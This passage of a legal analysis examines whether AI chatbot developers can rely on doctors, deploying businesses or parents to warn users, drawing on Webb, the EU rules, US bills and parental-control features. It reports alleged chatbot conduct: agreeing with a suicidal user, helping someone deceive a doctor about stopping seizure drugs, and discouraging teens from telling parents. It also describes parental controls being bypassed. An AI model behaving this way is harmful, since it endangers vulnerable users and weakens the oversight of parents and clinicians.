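According to Free Press Journal, the family argues that OpenAI could have prevented the death by making medical advice off-limits. A complete ban would also take away the answers about side effects that most doctors in the AMA survey wanted patients to have, and it would hurt people who have no doctor. OpenAI could restrict much less, for example by stopping ChatGPT from planning withdrawal from seizure drugs and from helping anyone deceive their doctor about it.

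### Therapy chatbots on prescription

A developer could have a real intermediary if patients could get the chatbot only from a clinician. In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults whom a clinician had diagnosed with major depression and who were not seeing a therapist. The FDA also asked how the risks would change if the company sold the chatbot over the counter to people without a diagnosis.

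The prescriber would fit the doctrine well at the start of treatment. She could decline to prescribe the chatbot to a patient with signs of psychosis, and choose medication or a human therapist for someone at high risk of suicide. She would know the patient's history and could face a malpractice suit if she prescribed carelessly. Section 6(d) of the Restatement covers devices sold on prescription, so the developer would not need to argue by analogy. The developer would have to tell her which patients did badly in trials and how often the chatbot missed a crisis.

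The prescriber's position would be weaker once treatment began. A patient might talk to the chatbot every night but see the prescriber only every few months, much as Carole MacDonald saw her gynecologist once a year. Unlike a pill, whose contents are fixed, the chatbot would change its replies in response to what the patient said, including any expression of despair. The developer could help by sending the prescriber regular summaries and urgent alerts, provided that someone had time to read them. If the developer knew that nobody did, it could not reasonably rely on the prescriber to intervene.

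A prescription chatbot that composes its own replies was still hypothetical in 2026. In 2024 the FDA cleared a simpler prescription product, Rejoyn, an app for adults who take antidepressants. It has brain-training exercises and short therapy lessons that its makers wrote in advance.

The prescription requirement would also restrict access to therapy chatbots less than it restricts access to drugs. A patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe lamotrigine cannot lawfully buy a similar drug over the counter, but one whose doctor refuses to prescribe a therapy chatbot can still ask ChatGPT to act as a therapist.

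### Illinois's restriction on AI therapy

Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The Act bars companies from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans that no licensed professional has reviewed and approved. Clients in lawful therapy therefore deal with a trained person who knows them and owes them a duty. The Act requires more human involvement than the FDA's hypothetical product, which would talk to patients by itself once a doctor had prescribed it. To sell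 such a product in Illinois, a company would have to argue that the Act did not apply or that federal device law overrode it.

The Act applies most clearly to products that companies sell as therapy. It exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that its product is an assistant for almost any use. A regulator could respond that the Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and that long conversations about a user's depression fit that definition whatever the company calls them. If the developer's reading is right, the Act does not cover the people most likely to be talking to a chatbot without a clinician.

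The Act also does not provide anyone with a therapist. In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were especially likely to use AI for mental health. An uninsured person in Illinois who loses access to an AI therapy app may find a low-fee clinic, but may also turn to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician supervises.

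## The view that the deploying business is the intermediary

When someone uses an AI model through another company's app, that company stands between the developer and the user, even if no clinician does. The developer can argue that this company, the deployer, should warn the user. The argument matters for wellness, tutoring and companion apps that run on someone else's model. It does not help OpenAI with ChatGPT, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

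The deployer chooses the audience. A hospital knows that its users are recovering heart patients, and a homework service knows that its users are children, but the developer may sell the same model to both. The deployer also writes the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which can turn a cautious assistant into a flirtatious character. The deployer can ask users their age, watch how they use the app and deal with their complaints. It must accept the developer's usage policy to get access to the model. A developer that had to warn all these users itself would probably write a notice too vague to help any of them.

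This argument is better than the one about a patient's own doctor, because the developer knows who its business customers are and can send them warnings. Suppliers of chemicals, raw materials and machine parts have made it for decades, and courts have developed rules for it that do not depend on a prescription.

### Section 388 and the *Webb* test

Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers suppliers who know or have reason to know that their goods are dangerous. Under comment n to that section, a supplier that warns only its immediate buyer has done enough only if it could reasonably expect the warning to reach the people who needed it to stay safe. A court should weigh how serious and how likely the harm is against the burden of warning those people directly. But the drafters did not expect suppliers to distrust everyone, because "modern life would be intolerable" if people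 could never rely on others to do their duty.

In 1990, a California appellate court applied comment n in *Persons v. Salomon North America*, a case about a rented ski binding that failed to release in a fall. The manufacturer knew that its bindings did not work with certain untreated plastic boots. It had taught the rental shop to recognize and treat those boots but had not warned skiers. The court held that the manufacturer had done enough, because it had no effective way to reach the shop's customers and the shop had its own legal duty to them.

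In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of California formally adopted this approach as the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe between 1969 and 1979. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had made the pipe, which contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos. Special Electric had brokered Johns-Manville's crocidolite purchases. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric. The trial judge then ruled for Special Electric despite the verdict, which the Supreme Court held was a mistake.

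Under the court's test, the supplier must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or that it knew the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product. Whether reliance was reasonable depends mainly on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could effectively warn users itself.

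Special Electric had trouble showing almost all of this. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Nothing in the trial record suggested that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

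Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the test too generous to suppliers. In her view, a supplier should have to warn the buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger, because putting a warning in a sales contract is such a small burden. Her objection applies even more strongly to AI developers, who send their business customers technical documentation anyway.

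*Webb* concerned a raw material, but the law firm Morrison Foerster argued in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) that the holding could apply to many kinds of component suppliers. Utah's Supreme Court has adopted the same standard of reasonableness, according to the American Law Institute. A court in California or Utah could apply it to a language model without changing the rule.

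### The component parts rule

An AI developer might prefer the component parts rule, because a supplier that qualifies has no duty to warn about the finished product. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective and caused the injury, or if the supplier substantially took part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective and caused the injury. The rule exists because a company that makes switches, for example, cannot keep track of every machine that contains one.

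California courts have applied a version of the rule to raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued a company that had supplied silicone compounds to the implants' manufacturer. The court held that the supplier owed the women no duty, even though it knew how the manufacturer used its silicone. The silicone was not inherently dangerous, the manufacturer was a sophisticated buyer that substantially changed the material, and the supplier had a limited role in making the implants.

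A general-purpose model, like silicone, can go into almost any product, but many deployers change it very little. They write a page of instructions and design a screen, while the developer runs the model on its own servers and generates every reply. The rule also gives no protection if the component is defective. The Restatement says that sand cannot be defectively designed, but a developer deliberately trains a model's conversational habits. If the model tends to agree with a hopeless user, that flaw may predate the deployer's involvement. A developer has a stronger claim to the rule's protection when the deployer created the danger, for example by retraining a cautious model to recommend drug doses.

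### A hospital that adapts a model for its patients

Suppose a hospital licenses a model, adapts it using the hospital's discharge instructions and offers it to patients on its website. A patient who takes verapamil asks the chatbot whether he can also take Paxlovid, and it wrongly answers that he can.

Under *Webb*, the developer would first have to show that it warned the hospital about this kind of error or knew the hospital was or should have been aware of it. The hospital's medical expertise is not enough to show this, because its pharmacists know that the two drugs interact but may not know how often this model misses interactions. Johns-Manville similarly knew about asbestos but apparently not about crocidolite. To warn the hospital adequately, the developer would have to say that the model misses serious interactions unless it can consult a drug database, and give the test results.

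A developer that had given this warning would have good grounds for relying on the hospital. The possible harm is grave, but the hospital has pharmacists who can understand the warning, a reputation to protect and a legal duty to its patients. Besides passing the warning on, it can connect the database or send every question about medication to a pharmacist. The developer doesn't know the patients' names and may have agreed not to read their messages. If the hospital launches the chatbot without the database, the patient's best warning claim is probably against the hospital.

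The developer could still lose this protection. The Supreme Court of California held that a supplier cannot reasonably ignore known facts showing a substantial risk that the buyer will not warn people. If the developer's engineers helped install the chatbot and saw that it had no database and no warning, the developer could not rely on its manual alone.

Of the deployers considered here, a hospital comes closest to meeting the four conditions for a sound intermediary. It controls who can log in, employs experts, has the patient's records and owes the patient a duty. However, those records and experts don't help a patient using the chatbot at midnight unless the hospital has built them into the service.

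### A companion character on a model the firm cannot inspect

Suppose two programmers launch an app whose chatbot plays a devoted romantic companion. They pay the model's developer for each reply and cannot see the model's training data, parameters or internal test results. A 19-year-old user who has told nobody else about her suicidal thoughts talks to the character for hours every night, and it starts to agree with her that things will not improve.

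The programmers have no training in mental health and can learn how the model behaves only by trying it. The developer could hardly claim that they should already have known about this danger, so it would need to have warned them about it specifically. Suppose it told them that the model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The developer's reliance on the programmers would still be hard to defend. The possible harm is death, and in *Webb* the court suggested that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may need to ask how the buyer warns people. The programmers also have a reason not to warn users. Comment n recognizes that a manufacturer may withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive, and few people would subscribe to a companion if warned that it might deepen their despair. A new firm has no record of care for the developer to check. It probably has a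 legal duty to warn its users, which the court considered significant, but a user's family would recover little from a firm with no money or insurance.

The developer is also much better able to reach users than Special Electric was. The court in *Webb* had in mind goods that the buyer receives in tank trucks and repackages, so the supplier's label never reaches the public. A developer that runs the model on its own servers supplies the words on the user's screen. It can train the model to drop the character and offer a crisis line, whatever the deployer's instructions. Cantil-Sakauye doubted the court's assumption even for raw materials, because information technology might let suppliers find and warn the people at risk.

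The developer could object that it does not know the user's age or whether the scene is fiction, and that many business customers do not want it to read their conversations. A clumsy intervention could also interrupt a novelist or embarrass someone who is in no danger. But the model can respond to signs of a crisis without any employee reading the text. The objection is stronger if the deploying business has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on its own computers. The developer then cannot see or change the replies, and its position is much like that of a supplier of raw asbestos.

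A cautious developer could require the programmers to submit their warnings, age checks and crisis plan before launch, and could test the finished character itself. These steps would make the developer's reliance more reasonable. The cost would be trivial for a hospital but might keep a small firm out of the market.

### What the developer has to disclose

Because the *Webb* test concerns the specific danger, the deployer needs to know which users are likely to be harmed, under what circumstances and how often. The companion firm would need to know how the model answers a suicidal user after several hundred messages, whether a romantic character makes the answers worse, and whether the firm's own instructions can switch off the crisis response. It would also need a new warning when the developer changes the model, which can happen without any change to the app.

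Developers publish part of this information. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, a useful warning for anyone building a companion. In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, it reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also planned to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The scores are less useful to the companion firm, because a model may do much worse when playing a possessive lover than when acting as an ordinary assistant.

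Usage policies deal with at-risk users more directly. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited customers from using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm, or to give tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review health care advice, including therapy and mental health guidance, before it reached the person concerned. It exempted wellness advice on subjects such as stress and sleep.

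The rules on medical advice require the deployer to put a professional between the model and the patient, which is meant to create a learned intermediary by contract. A hospital that followed Anthropic's rule would give patients protection close to what they get when a doctor prescribes a drug. But when a chatbot answers at midnight, there is usually no professional checking each reply. A developer that knows this and keeps selling access would have trouble proving that it relied on the rule. The exemption for wellness advice also leaves a gap, because a conversation about poor sleep can turn to suicidal thoughts.

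A prohibition also does not serve as a warning, because a firm can agree not to promote suicide without learning that the model might encourage a suicidal user even when no one has instructed it to.

As a contract, the policy binds only the developer and the deployer. The user has not agreed to it and loses no claim because of it, just as the medical society in *Davis* could not accept the risk of polio on behalf of the people it vaccinated. The developer can use the contract to suspend a careless deployer or to make the deployer reimburse it for a user's claim. A reimbursement clause decides which company finally pays, but its value depends on the deployer's ability to pay, so it is valuable against a large hospital and nearly worthless against two programmers.

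### Google's alleged part in Character.AI

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, raised the question of how far up the supply chain liability can extend. Sewell had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion app made by Character Technologies. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, which replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

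In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the claims against Google to continue. At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. She alleged that the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, first built its underlying model while working at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. In 2023 Google also began supplying specialized computing power. Garcia alleged that the app would not have been a product without it.

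Under the court's reasoning, Google would not have been a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. The court contrasted Garcia's case with an earlier one in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration alone did not amount to substantial participation in building the seats into the car, whereas Garcia alleged much deeper involvement. She identified the defect as the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

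Garcia could also pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and she pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA, the earlier model she said the app was based on. The court added that Google had tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a social network that offers the same service to everyone.

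Google denied making the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worried that the court's reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Developers might then offer only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. The ruling is narrower, because it relied on Google's unusually close relationship with the app's maker. But Goldman's concern has some basis, because a component maker can be liable for a defective component even if it had no part in building the product. Google also denied supplying the model, which an ordinary developer could not do. A plaintiff would still have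 to prove that the model was defective and caused the harm.

The case also illustrates why a buyer's knowledge alone does not discharge the supplier's duty to warn. According to Garcia, the founders of Character Technologies had built the model themselves, so the company would have been a very well-informed buyer. Under *Webb*, Google would still have had to show that it reasonably expected the company to warn teenagers and their parents.

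### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "deployer" as an organization that uses an AI system in its work, a narrower meaning than American writers often give the word. A business that builds an app on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is a provider of that system and has a provider's duties. The two programmers would therefore be providers, and so might a hospital that put its own adapted chatbot into service. The company that trained the model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model.

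The Act requires the model's provider to give businesses that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. This documentation resembles the warning to the buyer in *Webb*, except that the duty to provide it exists before anyone is hurt. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people to oversee them, but an ordinary companion app will often fall outside that class. The provider of the finished system must also ensure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Telling a suicidal user that the character is artificial does not warn her that it may make her worse.

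The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, governs compensation. It covers products that go on the market after that date and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product and against the maker of a defective component that made the product defective, if the product's maker built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. The component maker has a defense if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from the product's maker. The directive does not list reliance on a knowledgeable buyer as a defense.

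Suppose the companion app harms a user in Germany, partly because the model was defective and partly because the programmers ignored her complaints. Under the directive, she could recover the full amount from the developer even though the programmers contributed to the harm. The developer could then try to get a share back from them. Neither company could use a contract to exclude its liability to her. She would still have to prove the defect, though the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases. The developer might also argue that a chatbot's reply is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product.

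### Colorado and the AI LEAD Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given both developers and deployers a general duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the 2024 Act will never take effect and that the new law drops this duty. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

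The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, loans, housing and health care. It requires developers to give deployers much of what the *Webb* test would call for:

- the system's intended uses and its known harmful uses
- known limitations and risks, including when not to use the system
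- instructions for monitoring and human review
- notice of material updates

But Colorado's law exempts a chatbot that provides information or recommendations if it isn't marketed or intended for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. Most companion and general-purpose chatbots could qualify, so Colorado's list is a model for what developers could disclose, but it doesn't protect a suicidal user.

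The law's rules on contracts and fault also apply only to discrimination. In discrimination cases, courts divide fault according to each company's responsibility, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. Holland & Knight (2026) says the law also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

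The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would place much more of the responsibility on developers. A developer would be liable for harm caused by its failure to use reasonable care in design or warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose or function and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that considers lawsuits against its customers when it writes its usage policy would have a strong incentive to define the intended uses narrowly.

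In the companion case, the programmers could argue that they had modified nothing because the developer had allowed romantic characters. The court would have to dismiss the programmers at their request if the developer was in the case and able to pay, and if the programmers were not liable on other grounds. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the programmers would be liable in its place. The bill would also ban contract terms between the two companies that unreasonably limit liability. However, the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and an AI system can be an application. Programmers who wrote their own app might therefore count as its developers and lose this route to dismissal.

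The bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. For adults, the test for a warning is what an ordinary user would know, so a delusional or suicidal adult could have a weaker claim than a child. Legislative trackers list the bill as in committee since September 2025 (BillTrack50, *AI LEAD Act*) and show two more sponsors in March 2026 but no roll-call votes (PolicyRisk). Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy on a separate bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

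## The view that parents and platforms are the gatekeepers

Outside medicine, a parent probably comes closest to the position of a prescribing doctor, and AI companies spent much of 2026 building tools on that assumption. A parent knows a child's moods, friends and medical history, has legal authority over the child, and can take away the phone, while a business that builds an app on someone else's model usually knows its users only through their accounts.

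The law already relies on parents in this way. For example, the maker of a children's cough syrup prints the dose for the adult who pours it. A parent can also act on a warning that means little to the child. If a 14-year-old boy reads that long conversations with a chatbot may deepen depression, he may not think the warning applies to him, but his mother may have noticed that he has stopped seeing his friends. Unlike a company with a billion users, she can then make a rule for him alone, such as allowing homework questions but no conversations after ten at night.

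Parents do worse on expertise and legal duty. Few of them know how a model behaves after several hundred messages, so the developer would have to tell them. Parents must look after their children, but an injured child often cannot sue a parent for careless supervision, as is the case in New York. If the developer could escape liability by pointing to such a parent, nobody would compensate the child.

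*Reyes v. Wyeth* suggests how a court might treat this argument. Anita Reyes was a baby, so Wyeth had to warn her parents about the polio vaccine, and it lost because the warning never reached them. The court treated the parents as consumers deciding for their child, and their role did not excuse the manufacturer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer that relies on parents still has to get its warning to them.

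### How the controls work

OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Two sets of safeguards then apply, one of which works without a parent's involvement.

Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, which include the account's age, the hours when the person is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. In August the company built these protections into a separate version for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for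 Teens* (2026), this version is meant to reduce exposure to harmful content about topics such as self-harm and eating disorders, and it reminds teenagers to take breaks.

The other safeguards depend on a parent and a teenager linking their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and switch off features such as voice mode, image generation and memory. The teenager cannot change the parent's settings but can unlink the accounts at any time, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Unlinking sends the parent a notification but ends the controls and alerts.

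Linking also turns on safety notifications. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers decide whether the concern is serious enough to contact the parent. The message describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI started telling parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity, and it added the eating disorder alerts in August. The company cautions that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Parents cannot read their teenager's messages, and OpenAI's support staff will not release a transcript even after an alert.

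Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is part of Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, so parents control it through those apps' supervision tools. In April 2026 Meta began showing supervising parents the topics their teenager had asked about in the past week, according to its *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that when a teenager asks about one subject, the parent sees a general heading and every subject under it. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so a parent cannot tell a question about a sprained ankle from one about despair.

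In July, Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. An AI system flags the chats, and a person reviews each one before Meta contacts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The company's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) described a plan to let parents switch off Meta's AI characters but not its assistant. Meta now blocks all teenagers from using the characters, whatever their parents prefer.

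Character.AI made a similar change. In March 2025 it let teenagers send a parent a weekly report without chat logs, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Seven months later, after several lawsuits, it announced it would end under-18s' open-ended chats with its characters and add a new age check, Fortune (2025) reported. Parents can still see reports on activity and time spent, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. But the company no longer relies on parents to supervise the conversations that led to the lawsuits.

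| Chatbot | How a parent connects | What the parent learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Parent and teenager link accounts, and either can unlink | Alerts about self-harm, disordered eating or a ban for violence | All conversations |
| Meta AI | Supervision tools on Meta's apps | Up to ten topics from the past week, and alerts about suicide and self-harm | The teenager's messages and the replies |
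| Character.AI | The teenager shares a weekly report | Activity and time spent | Chat logs |

### How much parents know, and how many use the controls

A parent who does not know that a child uses a chatbot will not link accounts. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents in September and October 2025. It found that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Even if every parent who said yes was right, about one in five teenage users had a parent who did not know.

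Fewer parents probably know what the conversations are about. In Pew's survey, 12% of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. In the study by McBain and colleagues, few of the young people who had sought such advice had told a trusted adult.

A watchful parent may also see few warning signs. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a lawsuit in October 2026 over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. The group says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. The complaint alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. A system that looks for references to self-harm could miss much of a conversation like that. Adam Raine's parents, who are also suing OpenAI, found their son's conversations with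 ChatGPT only after his death.

It is harder to find out how many families use the controls. Meta reported in April 2026 that the number of US teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it didn't give either number. Snap's chief executive told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's, which is 2%. That figure is old and concerns a social network, and news of deaths may have made parents more willing to supervise chatbots. But uptake could double several times from 2% and still leave out most teenagers.

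Controls on the phone itself are more popular. In a 2025 survey for the Family Online Safety Institute, 47% of parents said they used them on their child's smartphone. These controls can block an app or limit time on it, but they do not alert a parent when a conversation turns to suicide.

Teenagers can often avoid parental controls. Soon after ChatGPT's came out, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. In the Swedish version of its launch announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI had acknowledged that people could bypass its guardrails if they tried.

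Age prediction partly closes this gap because it can apply teenage protections to an account that no parent has linked. But a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by The Decoder said that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases and that OpenAI had about 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million young people. OpenAI may have improved it since then. An error can also undo a family's precautions, since parental controls end when ChatGPT identifies a linked user as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies the parent, who would have to send a new invitation.

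A teenager can also move to another company's chatbot. Meta made this point about social media in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), where it urged TikTok and YouTube to copy its new limits because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another."

Parental controls can be very valuable to a family that uses them, since a single alert may save a life, but they do much less to support a developer's claim under *Webb* that it relied on parents. The developer can count how many of its known teenage users have a linked parent, and it knows that no parent will get an alert about the others.

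### Teenagers' privacy and dangerous homes

More effective controls would also be more intrusive. A 16-year-old girl may ask a chatbot about her sexuality, a possible pregnancy or her father's drinking because she cannot ask at home. If she expects the company to report her, she may not ask anyone, or she may use a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

Supporters of alerts accept that teenagers have a right to privacy but argue that a risk to life outweighs it. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, endorsed Meta's alerts on those grounds. OpenAI and Meta also limit the intrusion by reviewing cases before they send a self-harm alert and by keeping the teenager's messages private. Both accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies. This is a good argument for suicide alerts, but it does not justify giving parents transcripts of everything else.

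In most homes, a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation, but an alert could be dangerous if the parent is violent or is the reason for the child's despair. In a 2021 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey, about 11% of American high school students said that a parent or other adult at home had physically abused them during the pandemic. If a girl writes that she wants to die because of what her stepfather does, and he holds the linked account, the alert goes to him. A careful reviewer might spot the problem in that conversation, but not if the girl had mentioned the abuse only a month earlier or never mentioned it.

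Therapists also have to decide whether to involve a parent, but they have more information than an AI company's reviewer. In California, a minor aged 12 or older who is mature enough can consent to outpatient counseling. The therapist must involve a parent unless they consult the minor and then judge that doing so would be inappropriate. The AI company's reviewer has not met the family and cannot ask the teenager a question before deciding.

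The teenager's power to refuse or end the link weakens the controls elsewhere, but it is a safeguard in such a home. The safeguard is incomplete because ChatGPT tells the parent when a teenager unlinks. It might be better to let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor. OpenAI already lets adult users choose a trusted contact, while a teenager can link only to one parent or guardian at a time. Protections inside the chatbot, such as refusing to help a child plan a suicide, avoid the problem because they don't depend on how the parents behave.

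### What the states say OpenAI told parents

Even good parents need accurate information, and eight states allege that OpenAI misled them. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company separately in state courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that the complaints vary in how much they emphasize claims made to parents and dangers to children.

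The states allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app helped create a false appearance of safety. They also allege that some of the guardrails are easy to get around, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify children. Arizona further alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. If the state can prove that, ChatGPT undermined the supervision those teenagers were supposed to have. Bowen Wan's family makes a similar allegation about her doctors.

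OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures suggest most teenagers use it in ordinary ways, but they provide little information about the few who talk to it for hours, because a few heavy users may barely raise the average.

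The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, says OpenAI aimed safety messages at families in particular. One advertisement promised parents "always-on teen safety protections" in ChatGPT, plus parental controls, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida says the free version had no age verification and OpenAI did not require children to link to a parent, KRDO reports. The state also alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in Florida, despite the minimum age. OpenAI pointed to its age prediction, its more protective default for users of uncertain age and its tools for parents.

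In *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state's outside law firm, Keller Postman, also says that OpenAI marketed the ability to keep children's conversations hidden from parents, and that parents have no way to request them. This secrecy benefits a teenager with an abusive father. A company can reasonably keep a child's messages private, but if it does, it can't defend itself by saying that parents should have noticed what was going wrong in them.

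The October cases rest mainly on consumer protection law. In a failure-to-warn claim, a family has to show what the company should have told them and that the information would have prevented the harm. In a deception case, a state mainly has to show that the company's statements were misleading, and it can usually seek penalties without proving that any particular parent relied on them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the outcome may depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product.

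Assurances like these could also hurt a developer in an ordinary warning case, as the salesperson's false reassurance about asbestos did in *Webb*. A parent who reads that protections are always on has less reason to check a child's phone. Kentucky makes a comparable claim against Character.AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that the company told parents and minors the service was safe and age-appropriate but did not disclose that its chatbots could assure children that the bots were real.

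### Warnings to parents in the social media cases

The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that the company told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on August 6 a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change how young people can use its platforms. The order includes protections involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

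The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms and for failing to warn adequately of the danger. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who had started using the platforms as a child. Meta had blamed her troubles on her home life. Before the next trials, the two sides have also argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

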